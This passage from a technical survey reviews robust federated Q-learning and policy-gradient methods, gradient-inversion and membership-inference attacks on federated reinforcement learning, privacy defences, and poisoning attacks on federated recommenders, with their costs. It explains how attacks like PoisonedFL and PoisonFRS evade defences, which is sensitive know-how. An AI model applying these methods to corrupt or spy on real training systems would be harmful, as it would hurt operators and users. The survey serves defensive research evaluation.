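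The guarantee assumes that all the agents share one environment with finitely many states and actions, and that the server knows an upper limit on the fraction of agents that are adversarial. It also assumes that an agent can sample a next state for any combination of state and action at any time. This is possible in a simulator, but a physical robot can't jump to an arbitrary state.

The paper's only experiment uses a grid world with ten states and five actions. Adversarial agents added 10,000 to their reports, which caused large errors under plain averaging. Robust Fed-Q's estimates stayed near the correct values when 10 per cent of the agents were adversarial, and got closer as the number of agents rose from 50 to 1,000.

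The server could have rejected the false reports with a simple range check, because rewards were at most 1 and $\gamma$ was 0.5, so no true Q-value could exceed 2. The theorem also doesn't cover this experiment, since 10 per cent is above its limit of one in 16. For 1,000 agents, the paper's formula gives about 1,450 buckets.

### Learning from one continuing trajectory

In *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories*, Maity and Mitra (2026) extend their earlier method to agents that can't choose which state-action pairs to sample. In Robust Async-Fed-Q, each agent follows its own policy and observes one state and action at a time. Some pairs come up often and others rarely, so honest agents' targets differ in accuracy. For each pair, an agent averages the single-step targets from all its visits during the epoch, or sends zero if it made none.

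Most federated Q-learning methods let each agent update its table many times between communications. Maity and Mitra avoid this because agents see different data, so their tables would drift apart and give adversaries more opportunity to interfere. In the example above, suppose an agent corrected its estimate after every draw with a step size of 0.1. The latest draws would always count most, so the estimate's standard deviation would stay at about 0.21 however many draws the agent made. Averaging 100 draws with the table held fixed gives 0.09, and more draws reduce it further.

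The server uses a version of the trimmed mean instead of median-of-means. It randomly splits the reports into two halves and uses the first half to set a lower and an upper limit. It then replaces any report in the second half that falls outside these limits with the nearer limit, and averages that half. If the limits are 2.6 and 3.0 and the second half contains 2.7, 2.8, 2.9 and 100, the server counts the 100 as 3.0 and gets an average of 2.85. The paper allows any adversarial share below a half, but its formula puts the lower limit below the upper one only if the share is under one in 16.

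For independent draws, the error is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^{2.5}\sqrt{\lambda T}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} + \alpha\sqrt{\log(1/\alpha)}\right)$$

where $T$ is now the number of steps each agent takes and $\lambda$ is the share of steps it spends on the least-visited combination. If that share is 1 per cent, an agent needs 100 steps for every useful observation of that combination. As before, more agents reduce only the first term, while more steps reduce both.

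Successive steps of a real trajectory aren't independent. The proof therefore keeps only every $\tau$-th step, with $\tau$ large enough that the agent's state barely depends on where it was $\tau$ steps earlier. This replaces $T$ with $T/\tau$, so both parts of the error grow by a factor of $\sqrt{\tau}$.

### How much of the adversaries' error is unavoidable

Maity and Mitra also prove a lower bound. For example, suppose two environments each have one state and one action, with average rewards of 0.50 and 0.51 and a standard deviation of 1. Each agent reports 100 rewards. With a million honest agents, the server could easily tell the environments apart. But if each agent has a 5 per cent chance of being adversarial, the adversaries can invent rewards that make the reports follow exactly the same distribution in both environments. No method can then distinguish them, even if the agents send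 raw data.

In general, for any method there is an environment where, with probability at least ¼, the error is at least of order

$$\frac{\alpha}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{T}}$$

An appendix adds a factor of $\sqrt{\lambda}$ to the denominator, but the main text describes this as work in progress. The next table compares the adversaries' part of each bound with the error of one agent training alone, ignoring constants and the discount factor.

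| Adversarial share | Robust Fed-Q | Robust Async-Fed-Q | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.021 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 0.22 | 0.087 | 0.05 |

Maity and Mitra's upper and lower bounds nearly match, as they claim, in the adversarial share and the amount of data, but they depend very differently on the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this difference makes the upper bound about 32 times the lower one, so there may be room for a better method or a tighter proof.

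### When agents explore different regions

The guarantee also holds when each agent explores only part of the environment. For each state-action pair, the server uses only the agents that can reach it. The number of agents in the bound then becomes the size of the smallest such group, and the limit on adversaries applies to each group separately.

If only 20 of 500 agents can reach a certain state, two adversarial agents among them make up 10 per cent of that group, which is too many for the algorithm to tolerate, although they are only 0.4 per cent of all agents. Rarely used items create the same weakness in recommenders. The algorithm also takes the groups as given. If agents could declare which states they visit, an attacker could claim to visit the rarest ones.

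### Tests of Robust Async-Fed-Q

The experiment with continuing trajectories used a ring of six states with two actions, 1,600 agents and four adversaries. In this setting, the theorem applies when each agent keeps only one step in 140. When each agent was limited to 8,400 steps, this left 60 usable steps and gave an error of 4.98. Keeping every step reduced the error to 0.02, but that version has no proof.

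Other tests covered four kinds of attack, including one in which adversarial agents report the honest average plus one standard deviation. Robust Async-Fed-Q had almost the same error under all four, but only five of the 2,000 agents were adversarial. Under plain averaging, adversarial agents made the Q-table useless even when they were only 0.1 per cent of the total.

Maity and Mitra also ran tests on four small standard problems, with 0.25 per cent of the agents acting as adversaries. Increasing the number of agents from 1,600 to 4,800 roughly halved the error on CliffWalking (from 0.26 to 0.13) and FrozenLake (from 0.21 to 0.10). On Blackjack, the error fell from 0.19 to 0.16 and stopped improving after 2,400 agents. The Taxi results are inconsistent, because the error for 1,600 agents is 0.30 with adversaries in one comparison but 0.51 without them in another. In all four problems, each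 agent got one independent draw from every combination per epoch, so the tests don't involve continuing trajectories.

### Agreeing on a policy without a server

The methods so far all need a server that every agent trusts. Jordan, Fan and colleagues remove it in *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence*. Their method, DecByzPG, gives each agent its own copy of the policy. In each round:

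1. Each agent plays some trajectories and sends its policy gradient to all the others. A shared random number tells everyone whether to play a large batch or a small one that only corrects the previous estimate.
2. Each agent combines the gradients it receives with a robust rule and updates its own policy.
3. The agents exchange their updated policies several times to bring them closer together.

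The third step is needed because a malicious agent can send different gradients to different agents, leaving honest agents with different policies. The agents use a procedure called averaging agreement, in which each exchange at least halves the largest distance between the policies of a large group of honest agents, without moving their average too far. If three honest agents have values of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.8 for some weight, three exchanges reduce the largest distance from 0.8 to at most 0.1. The number of exchanges needed grows only logarithmically as the required distance shrinks, but each exchange requires every agent to send its full policy to every other agent, which takes 156 messages with 13 agents.

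DecByzPG tolerates malicious agents if they make up less than a quarter of the total, so at most three out of 13. ByzPG, the version with a trusted server, tolerates anything below half, so at most six out of 13. Different agents may be malicious in different rounds, but the proof assumes that they can't alter the policy stored on their own device. Otherwise, an agent that behaved honestly again would still spread a corrupted policy. The proof also requires agents to have a common environment and messages between honest agents to arrive unchanged and on time. Unlike FedPG-BR's proof, it assumes a limit only on the variance of the gradients, so it allows an occasional extreme trajectory.

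To bring the expected length of the gradient down to about $\epsilon$, each of $N$ agents needs a number of trajectories of order

$$\frac{\alpha^{3/2}}{\epsilon^4} + \frac{\alpha^{1/2}}{N\epsilon^4} + \frac{\alpha^{1/2}}{N^{1/2}\epsilon^3} + \frac{1}{N\epsilon^3}$$

The first term comes from the malicious agents, and adding more agents doesn't reduce it if the malicious share stays the same. Only the last two terms apply to ByzPG, and both shrink as $N$ grows.

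An agent training alone needs about $1/\epsilon^3$ trajectories. With three malicious agents out of 13, and ignoring constants, ByzPG needs about a fifth as many per agent at any accuracy. DecByzPG's bound is better than training alone only when $\epsilon$ is above about 0.19, so the theory does not guarantee that joining the group is worthwhile for more accurate results.

Jordan and colleagues tested DecByzPG on Cart Pole and LunarLander with three malicious agents out of 13. These agents acted at random, sent large noise, or sent gradients chosen to make the average close to zero. DecByzPG learned almost as fast as an unprotected group that was not under attack, and faster than a single agent training alone.

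On Cart Pole, noise and cancelled gradients were highly effective against the unprotected group, while random actions had almost no effect. Fan and colleagues had found that random actions stopped unprotected methods from learning, so this attack's effect seems to depend on the training method. On LunarLander, random actions were enough to make the unprotected group fail.

The agreement step is mainly meant to counter attacks that send different gradients to different agents, but none of the three attacks, as described, does this. The unprotected group lacked both the robust rule and the agreement step, so the comparison doesn't show how much the agreement step contributes.

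## Reconstructing an agent's experience from its gradients

In DecByzPG, every agent sends its policy gradient to all the others, so any of them could try to recover private experience from it. In systems with a server, the server's operator could do the same. *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning* tests how much an attacker can recover this way. When a gradient comes from a single step in the environment, the attack recovers the agent's state almost perfectly and usually its action too. The attack becomes less accurate as the gradient covers more steps, and the paper tests at most ten.

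### Searching for data that match a gradient

In gradient inversion, the attacker knows the model and the gradient that a client computed with it. They start with random data and repeatedly adjust it until its gradient matches the client's. If the client trained on a photograph, the result may be a recognisable copy of it.

In the FRL version, the agents upload gradients of a value function such as the Q-function described in the first section. The attacker wants to recover a whole transition, which consists of a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. For one transition, the agent's loss is

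$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(Q(s,a) - y\big)^2$$

Here $y$ is the Q-learning target, the reward plus $\gamma$ times the highest Q-value in the next state. The agent computes $y$ with an older copy of the network and treats it as a constant, so the gradient is $Q(s,a) - y$ multiplied by the gradient of $Q(s,a)$.

### Two transitions with the same gradient

Suppose the Q-function is a weighted sum of one number for the state and one for the action, with weights of 1 and 0.5 and a bias of 0. The agent is in state 1 and takes action 2, so its estimated Q-value is 2. The table shows two possible outcomes, with $\gamma = 0.9$.

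| | Transition A | Transition B |
|---|---|---|
| State and action | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Reward | 1 | 1.9 |
| Highest Q-value in the next state | 3 | 2 |
| Target | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Gradient for the two weights and the bias | (−1.7, −3.4, −1.7) | (−1.7, −3.4, −1.7) |

The attacker can divide the first two numbers in the gradient by the third to recover the state, 1, and the action, 2. The third number also shows that the target was 1.7 above the estimate. But the attacker can't tell from the gradient how much of the target came from the reward and how much from the next state. A larger network doesn't help the attacker, because the reward and the next state still affect the gradient only through the target.

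The division also works on real networks. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* that it gives the exact input if the first layer is fully connected and only one example activates a given neuron. If several examples activate the neuron, it gives a mixture of them.

### How the attack narrows the candidates

The attack, called RGIA, adds three penalties to the search:

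$$\min_{\tilde s,\tilde a,\tilde r,\tilde s'}\ \lVert \nabla L_{\text{fake}} - \nabla L_{\text{real}} \rVert^2 + \lambda_s \lVert \tilde s - \mu_s \rVert^2 + \lambda_r R(\tilde r) + \lambda_f \lVert f(\tilde s,\tilde a) - \tilde s' \rVert^2$$

- **State.** The first penalty keeps the reconstructed state $\tilde s$ close to the average state, $\mu_s$.
- **Reward.** $R$ is zero for rewards within the environment's possible range and grows outside it. If rewards can't exceed 1, this counts against transition B.
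- **Dynamics.** The attacker trains a model, $f$, to predict the next state from the state and action. If it predicts a next state with a value of 3, this also favours transition A.

The attacker needs some real transitions to estimate the average state and train the model. About 3,000, or 0.3 per cent of a training set of one million, were enough. With only 500, the state penalty made the reconstructions worse. A server like FedPG-BR's, which has its own copy of the environment, could generate these transitions itself.

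*Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning* also presents a theorem that the penalties shrink the set of solutions. The proof shows that the best solution can't have a higher total loss than the real transition. Suppose all the penalty weights are 1, the real state is 0.2 from the average, and the model's prediction of the next state is off by 0.1. The real transition's loss is then 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05, so the reconstructed state must be within about 0.22 of the average. Many wrong states could meet this condition. The theorem doesn't show that the real transition is the only solution, or that gradient descent will find the best one.

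### What the attack recovered

The experiments used three agents and a server. The image tasks were Atari games and Car Racing, and the others included four simulated robots and FrozenLake, a small grid game. RGIA generally did better than four attacks adapted from image models (DLG, GradInversion, GIFD and DFLeak), although all of them did well on FrozenLake.

With well-chosen penalty weights, RGIA recovered 93 per cent of actions in Pong and 89 per cent in Qbert. The reconstructed screens scored 0.96 and 0.98 for structural similarity (SSIM), where identical images score 1. Without the state penalty, the scores were still 0.93 and 0.91, so most of the information did not come from that penalty. High scores can be misleading because screens from the same game share most of their background. In Seaquest, DLG produced a convincing screen with the divers missing.

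For Walker2d, the dynamics penalty raised the share of recovered actions from 77 to 88 per cent, while the error in the recovered states was tiny with or without it. If the Q-network's first layer is fully connected and takes the state and action as inputs, the division above should recover both exactly. A single gradient may therefore reveal more than this attack recovers.

The evidence that next states can be reconstructed is weaker. The paper's "transition error" compares the reconstructed next state with the one predicted by the attacker's own model, not with the actual next state. In a highly random environment, the predicted and actual states could differ widely.

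The penalties did make repeated attempts agree more closely. The paper reports that they reduced the average distance between reconstructions by more than 60 per cent, but its figures show reductions of 62 per cent for Breakout, 55 per cent for Seaquest and only 19 per cent for the simulated robot Ant.

### Larger batches and several local steps

The next table shows the mean squared error of the reconstructed states, and how long the attack took, when the gradient covered several transitions.

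| Transitions | Pong, error | Pong, time | Hopper, error | Hopper, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000008 | 44 s | 0.000001 | 17 s |
| 3 | 0.0003 | 253 s | 0.00004 | 18 s |
| 5 | 0.001 | 292 s | 0.00008 | 30 s |
| 8 | 0.007 | 362 s | 0.0001 | 62 s |
| 10 | 0.044 | 361 s | 0.0003 | 91 s |

In Pong, reconstructions from batches of more than three transitions were often only noise. Hopper remained vulnerable with batches of ten, but real updates can cover far more transitions. In FedPG-BR's Cart Pole tests, each agent's update covered about 16 whole trajectories, which can contain thousands of transitions.

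The paper has no test in which agents take several training steps before uploading, as they do in the PPO systems that Ma and colleagues attacked. Such agents upload the total change in their weights. Each step's gradient depends on weights that the server never sees, so the attacker has to simulate all of the local training.

Experiments with images suggest that inversion is much harder when clients train for many steps. In *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy*, Zhu, Huang and Xie (2024) tested nine attacks on such clients. With about 500 images per client and batches of ten, the best method that only matched gradients produced vaguely recognisable pictures. With ten times as many images per client, it produced only blocks of colour.

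Guo and colleagues conclude that taking several local steps is itself a defence, but their results depend on whether the server knows the local training settings. After five passes over the local data in batches of 16, the reconstructions had an SSIM of 0.13 if the server treated the upload as a single gradient. If it simulated the training with the correct settings, the SSIM was 0.53, slightly higher than after one pass (0.51). Servers often choose these settings themselves, so 0.53 may be the more realistic figure.

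### How far the evidence from images applies

Modern image models can resist inversion even when the client trains on a single image for one step. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, attacked five such models, giving the attacker the correct labels. The attack recovered a partly recognisable picture from only one, Swin-T. In another test, changing the order of operations within ResNet-18's layers determined whether the attack worked.

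These results are more reassuring for agents that learn from camera images than for those that learn from a few sensor readings. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, whereas Hopper's state has 11 and its action has three. Valadi and colleagues say they don't know whether their conclusions apply to other kinds of data. They also describe a Swedish project in which two healthcare providers used tables of patient data to predict readmissions after heart failure. The privacy regulator concluded that gradient inversion could expose patients' information, and the providers did not extend the project.

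Valadi and colleagues also assume that the server follows the protocol. A malicious server can add a layer designed to separate the examples in a batch. In tests by Guo and colleagues, this attack recovered at least 60 images exactly from batches of 64, but clients can detect the added layer by inspecting the model.

Attacks are also still improving. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) cites work that extends attacks to large batches, several rounds of training and language models. *No More Guessing* (2026) presents a "verifiable" attack.

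### Membership inference from a trained policy

An attacker who can't reconstruct a trajectory may still be able to tell whether an agent trained on it. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gomrokchi, Amin and colleagues, 2021) tested this on centralised training, not FRL. The attack targeted BCQ, which learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories, and the attacker could see only how the trained policy behaved.

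The attacker trains a copy of the system on other data, so they know which trajectories it was trained on. They pair each recorded trajectory with one that the trained policy produces from the same starting state, and keep only the actions. They then train a classifier to predict from each pair whether the recorded trajectory was in the training data, and apply the classifier to the real target system.

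Across three simulated robots, the attack's accuracy exceeded 84 per cent for single trajectories and 97 per cent for groups. It worked better on longer trajectories, and shuffling the steps used to train the classifier made it less accurate. However, BCQ learns to act like the policy that collected its data, so if the members and non-members came from different policies, the classifier may partly have recognised a style of behaviour instead of individual trajectories.

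In FRL, a server could also use each agent's updates, which would make the attack easier. An attacker who sees only the final policy might find it harder, because that policy combines the experience of many agents.

### Privacy defences and their effect on return

Researchers proposed adding noise to FRL several years before RGIA. *Federated Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhuo, Feng and colleagues, 2019) applies Gaussian noise to the information that agents share, and tests the method on a grid world and on extracting actions from text. *Federated Recommendation System via Differential Privacy* (Li, Song and Fragouli, 2020) studies bandits, a simpler problem in which agents repeatedly choose between options but have no changing state. It analyses the trade-off between privacy and regret, the reward lost by not always choosing the best option.

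More data can ease this trade-off. If an agent adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 to its total reward from an option, the average reward shifts by about 0.1 after 100 tries, but only by about 0.001 after 10,000.

*Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning* measures how noise affects both RGIA and the learned policy. Each cell shows the policy's return, followed by the share of actions the attacker recovered.

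| Variance of the noise | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 95.5 / 81% | 108.7 / 84% | 89.6 / 79% |
| 0.0001 | 90.5 / 78% | 101.7 / 80% | 85.6 / 76% |
| 0.001 | 73.5 / 63% | 89.7 / 71% | 68.4 / 69% |
| 0.01 | 35.0 / 10% | 42.6 / 13% | 41.3 / 14% |
| 0.1 | 20.3 / 2% | 34.5 / 9% | 21.6 / 10% |

Noise with a variance of 0.01 largely stopped the attack, but the return was 54 to 63 per cent lower than with the weakest noise. Laplace noise gave similar results. The paper calls this differential privacy, but it doesn't describe clipping the gradients first or state a privacy bound $\varepsilon$.

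Noise could reduce the return much less in a larger system, because independent noise partly cancels when the server averages the updates. With 300 agents instead of three, each upload could have noise with a variance of 0.01, yet this would disturb the average only as much as a variance of 0.0001 does in these tests, where it reduced the return by about 5 per cent.

Rounding gradients to fewer bits also protected the data but lowered the return. In Hopper, 8-bit gradients raised the error in the reconstructed states to 0.038 but gave a return of only 70.3, and 4-bit gradients gave 34.6. With homomorphic encryption, the attack failed and the return was 93.7. The paper's main text nevertheless describes encryption as insufficient, while its appendix describes it as effective but computationally demanding. Encryption would also hide the updates from filters such as FedPG-BR's.

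Larger batches avoid that conflict because they make inversion harder, at least in the small tests above, and also help the filter, but they take longer to collect.

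## Whether defences are scarce: surveys, benchmarks and deployed systems

In 2023, Sun and colleagues concluded that no defence worked against the latest poisoning attacks while keeping a federated recommender accurate. A claim that defences are scarce could mean that researchers have proposed few, or that few of those proposed work.

### Counting attacks and defences

The table counts only methods designed for federated recommenders or FRL. It leaves out general rules such as the median and Krum, and methods like FRU that repair a model after an attack. Variants from the same paper count once, and a paper with both an attack and a defence adds one to each column.

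| Setting and source | Poisoning attacks | Poisoning defences |
|---|---|---|
| Recommenders, Sun and colleagues | 4 | 2 |
| Recommenders, Mi and colleagues | 12 | 5 |
| Recommenders, both surveys plus the papers in earlier sections | 16 | 11 |
| FRL, papers in earlier sections | 4 | 8 |

Sun and colleagues list seven defences, five of which are general rules. The other two are A-FRS, which applies Krum to gradients in recommenders trained with momentum, and FSAD, which trains a classifier on four features of the uploaded gradients to detect false ones. Both cast doubt on the claim that UNION was the first defence specialised for federated recommenders.

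Neither appears in the 2025 survey by Mi and colleagues. Their five are UNION, the clipping defence published with PAMN, and three others:

- CrossEU looks for uploads that don't fit the usual update patterns of genuine users.
- GuardCQ detects malicious interactions by measuring contributions.
- ConDA combines gradients using contribution scores and a decentralised vote.

The survey leaves out HiCS, rCL4FedRec and mixed-RFA. It describes the attack by Zhang, Li and colleagues that exploits popular items, but not the defence they published with it. Its coverage ends in early 2025, so some papers were published too late to be included. All the poisoning work it covers concerns recommenders that learn mainly from users' interactions. It also lists 25 systems that combine several platforms' data, use pictures and text, or build on language models, but these appear to include no poisoning attacks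 or defences.

For inference, the same survey describes two attacks and five defences, so defences outnumber attacks.

The FRL row comes from individual papers rather than a survey, so it probably misses some work. Its attacks are AdAMInG, Ma and colleagues' reward poisoning, the Normalized attack, and Zheng and Chen's attack on uncertain states. Its defences are FedPG-BR, weighting by performance, the ensemble, DecByzPG, SecApp, the two robust Q-learning methods, and the 2024 policy-gradient method with a global convergence guarantee.

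In FRL, the defences largely came first. The defence FedPG-BR dates from 2021, and in 2025 Fang and colleagues described their model poisoning attacks as the first on Byzantine-robust FRL. Until then, designers had tested their defences mostly against simple attacks or ones borrowed from image classification.

Few defences have been tested independently, although the counts don't support the claim that few exist. Seven of the 11 recommender defences appeared in the same paper as a new attack, so their designers chose or built the attack they defended against. In the studies described in earlier sections, HiCS is the only recommender defence that other researchers tested, and PoisonFRS got past it. In FRL, FedPG-BR did well in its designers' tests but later failed against the Normalized attack.

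Defences for federated learning in general have similar problems. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 papers from leading venues and found that many tested defences in ways that can make a weak one look strong. About 30 per cent used only MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which models are hard to poison, and 40 per cent used simplistic attacks.

### What the benchmarks cover

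A shared benchmark would let researchers test every defence against the same attacks under the same conditions. FLPoison, which Zhang and colleagues built for their *SoK* paper, does this for federated image classification. It has 15 attacks, 17 defences and three training algorithms. Eight of the attacks alter the updates, two alter the training data and five do both.

None of the 15 attacks in FLPoison is specific to recommenders or FRL. Zhang and colleagues mostly chose widely cited methods, which favours older work on images. Most of the backdoors are built for labelled images, but one, Neurotoxin, is still relevant to recommenders. It puts the backdoor in weights that honest clients rarely change, so their updates don't erase it, much as an attacker can take over an item that few people use.

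Recommender researchers also have ARLib, a library of 15 poisoning attacks that Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) released with their survey, *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems*. The library does not collect defences, and the survey mainly covers centralised recommenders.

The recommender and FRL papers in earlier sections use many of the same datasets and simulators, but each appears to set up its own tests, and the set-up can reverse the result. PoisonFRS, for example, succeeded on Steam in its designers' set-up but failed in Yan and colleagues'. Without a common procedure, it is hard to tell whether a defence works or the test happened to suit it.

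### How many clients an attacker could control

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) that research on poisoning assumes far too many malicious clients. The earlier papers they reviewed on untargeted attacks and defences assumed that 20 to 50 per cent of clients were malicious. They estimate that an attacker on a large production system could control at most 0.1 per cent of clients for data poisoning, and 0.01 per cent for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the device's software.

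Shejwalkar and colleagues' main example is Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, which has about a billion installations. Controlling 25 per cent of them would take 250 million phones, and controlling 0.01 per cent would take 100,000. At their figure of about $25 per device, 100,000 phones would cost $2.5 million. The attacker would also have to avoid detection and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the app. They point out that anyone with so many phones could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware.

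They then tested attacks at these levels on two image datasets and Purchase, a dataset of shopping records. The table shows accuracy when the server takes a plain average.

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% | Model poisoning, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

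Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even the plain average is highly robust. This is hard to accept for model poisoning, which lowered accuracy by 10 points on FEMNIST and 9 on Purchase. Elsewhere they call a smaller fall, from 85 per cent to between 78 and 82 per cent, significant for a production system. They also say that the plain average is the only rule in practical use, so the rule with the weakest results is the one operators used.

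The case for simple defences is much stronger. With robust aggregation rules, accuracy fell by less than 1 per cent in most tests, even when 1 per cent of clients were malicious. Norm clipping protected the model as well as more complicated rules did. Limiting how much data each client could contribute also worked well against data poisoning.

All these tests used untargeted attacks on classifiers. Shejwalkar and colleagues also assume that the operator already keeps out fake accounts. They say that if an attacker could run millions of fake accounts, the operator should fix that before deploying federated learning.

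### What later studies found

Some later work supports their argument. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) found that data poisoning by up to 5 per cent of clients had a negligible effect on accuracy. Even when 40 per cent of clients were malicious, they did little harm if each poisoned only a quarter of its data. *BadSampler* (2024) presents an attack designed to work within Shejwalkar and colleagues' limits.

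Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, accept that compromising many real devices costs too much and use fake clients instead, since an attacker can simulate many phones on one laptop. Their attack, PoisonedFL, needs neither honest clients' data nor knowledge of the server's defence.

PoisonedFL is based on the observation that the updates sent by older attacks partly cancel out from round to round. If an attacker pushes a weight up by 0.1 in one round and down by 0.1 in the next, the weight ends up where it started. In a test on MNIST, one older attack reversed its direction for more than 35 per cent of the weights in every round. PoisonedFL chooses a random direction for each weight at the start and keeps it throughout training. If the model isn't moving as planned, the attacker assumes that the server is filtering out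 the updates and sends smaller ones.

PoisonedFL used one fake client for every five genuine ones and broke eight defences, often leaving the model no better than random guessing. Xie and colleagues also designed a detector for clients that always push in the same direction, but the attack evaded it by reversing a few directions at random in each round. PoisonFRS is similarly consistent, because its fake accounts keep pulling the promoted item towards the same embedding.

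Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, explain much of the disagreement by distinguishing fake clients from compromised ones. They say that well-protected services such as Gboard can keep out large numbers of fake clients, but that a model trained on the users of a social network with many fake accounts could be exposed. They also tested a mixed attack, in which the attacker compromises a few real devices and uses their data to train an image generator, whose images help the fake clients produce more harmful updates.

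The next table shows their results on CIFAR10 when the server used the median and 20 per cent of clients were malicious. Random guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy.

| Compromised clients | Fake clients | Estimated cost | Best accuracy reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 251 | $251 | 32.8% |
| 1 | 249 | $250 | 13.3% |
| 5 | 244 | $500 | 11.5% |
| 200 | 0 | $20,000 | 10.6% |

One real device made the fake clients almost as damaging as 200 compromised clients, at about an eightieth of the cost. This comparison is based on the assumptions that an attacker rents hijacked devices for $1 each and that one in 100 has the right app and real data.

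High percentages remain common in research. Khan and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Back to the Drawing Board*, used 20 per cent by default to keep their results comparable with earlier work. *XFED* (2026) reports tests with 1 to 30 per cent, including some with 10,000 clients.

### Whether the limits apply to recommenders and FRL

The argument is considerably weaker for recommenders because accounts are cheap. The 0.01 per cent limit reflects the cost of breaking into phones, whereas PoisonFRS needs only new accounts. On Yelp it used accounts equal to 0.05 per cent of users. On a service with a million users, that would be 500 accounts, or about $500 if each costs about a dollar.

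PipAttack and FedRecAttack are less plausible at this scale because they needed far larger shares of malicious users in their original tests. None of the recommender attacks in earlier sections was tested at 0.01 per cent or below, partly because the datasets are too small. In MovieLens-1M, for example, 0.01 per cent of users is less than one person.

A percentage of all users is also a poor measure of the threat to an obscure item, because the attacker only has to outnumber the devices that drew it as a negative sample. With one negative per interaction and every device taking part, the number of accounts needed, as a share of all users, is roughly

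$$\frac{\text{interactions per user}}{\text{items in the catalogue}}$$

For a shop with a million items and 100 interactions per customer, this is 0.01 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent for Steam. An attacker within Shejwalkar and colleagues' strictest limit could therefore match the number of honest updates to an obscure product, which is enough to break the median. If the shop had a million customers, the attacker would need 100 accounts.

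An operator could make accounts harder to create by checking identities, requiring a purchase or verifying that the app runs on a real phone. It could also delay new accounts from joining training. These measures would support the assumption in *Back to the Drawing Board*, but the recommender studies didn't test them.

FRL systems can be so small that the percentage of malicious agents means little, since one agent in ten is already 10 per cent. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unlikely when the clients are a few organisations, such as banks, that have contracts with each other and professionally maintained software. A company's own fleet of robots would be similar. This reasoning doesn't cover a system that anyone can join by buying a device, which is the example Ma and colleagues give.

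### Evidence from deployed systems

Shejwalkar and colleagues name three of the best-known deployments of federated learning: next-word prediction in Gboard, speech recognition in Apple's Siri and credit-risk prediction at WeBank, a Chinese bank. None of them is a recommender of the kind studied here or an FRL system.

In their survey, Sun and colleagues mention two deployed federated recommenders. One, by Tan and colleagues, runs in a content recommendation app. The other recommends healthcare services using data from healthcare providers and mobile network operators, and it improved precision by 9.71 per cent. Its participants are organisations, so an attacker couldn't join by opening a user account. Both examples are second-hand, and Sun and colleagues don't say how either system handles malicious updates.

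*On-Device Recommender Systems* (Yin, Qu and colleagues, 2024) lists Taobao's EdgeRec and Kuaishou's short-video recommender as real applications. These examples don't show that federated training is in use, because a phone can run a model that the company trained centrally without sending any training updates. The FRL experiments in earlier sections mostly used games and simulated robots or vehicles, so they provide little evidence about deployed systems.

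A lack of reported attacks on deployed systems would be weak evidence that they are safe. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that an operator whose model reaches 80 per cent accuracy may never learn that it could have reached 85. A promotion attack can leave accuracy almost unchanged, and the promoted item may just look newly popular. The operator can't inspect users' histories or, with secure aggregation, their individual updates. Companies may also have commercial reasons not to publish what they find.

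Attacks on centralised recommenders are separate evidence. Their attackers typically add fake profiles or interactions to data that the company holds and can inspect afterwards. A successful attack therefore shows that someone has a motive and can obtain accounts, but not that false gradients would work. Some weaknesses may be common to both settings, though. Wang and colleagues describe research showing that contrastive learning can make recommenders easier to poison because it spreads their embeddings evenly. Yuan, Yang and colleagues found the same problem in a federated recommender.
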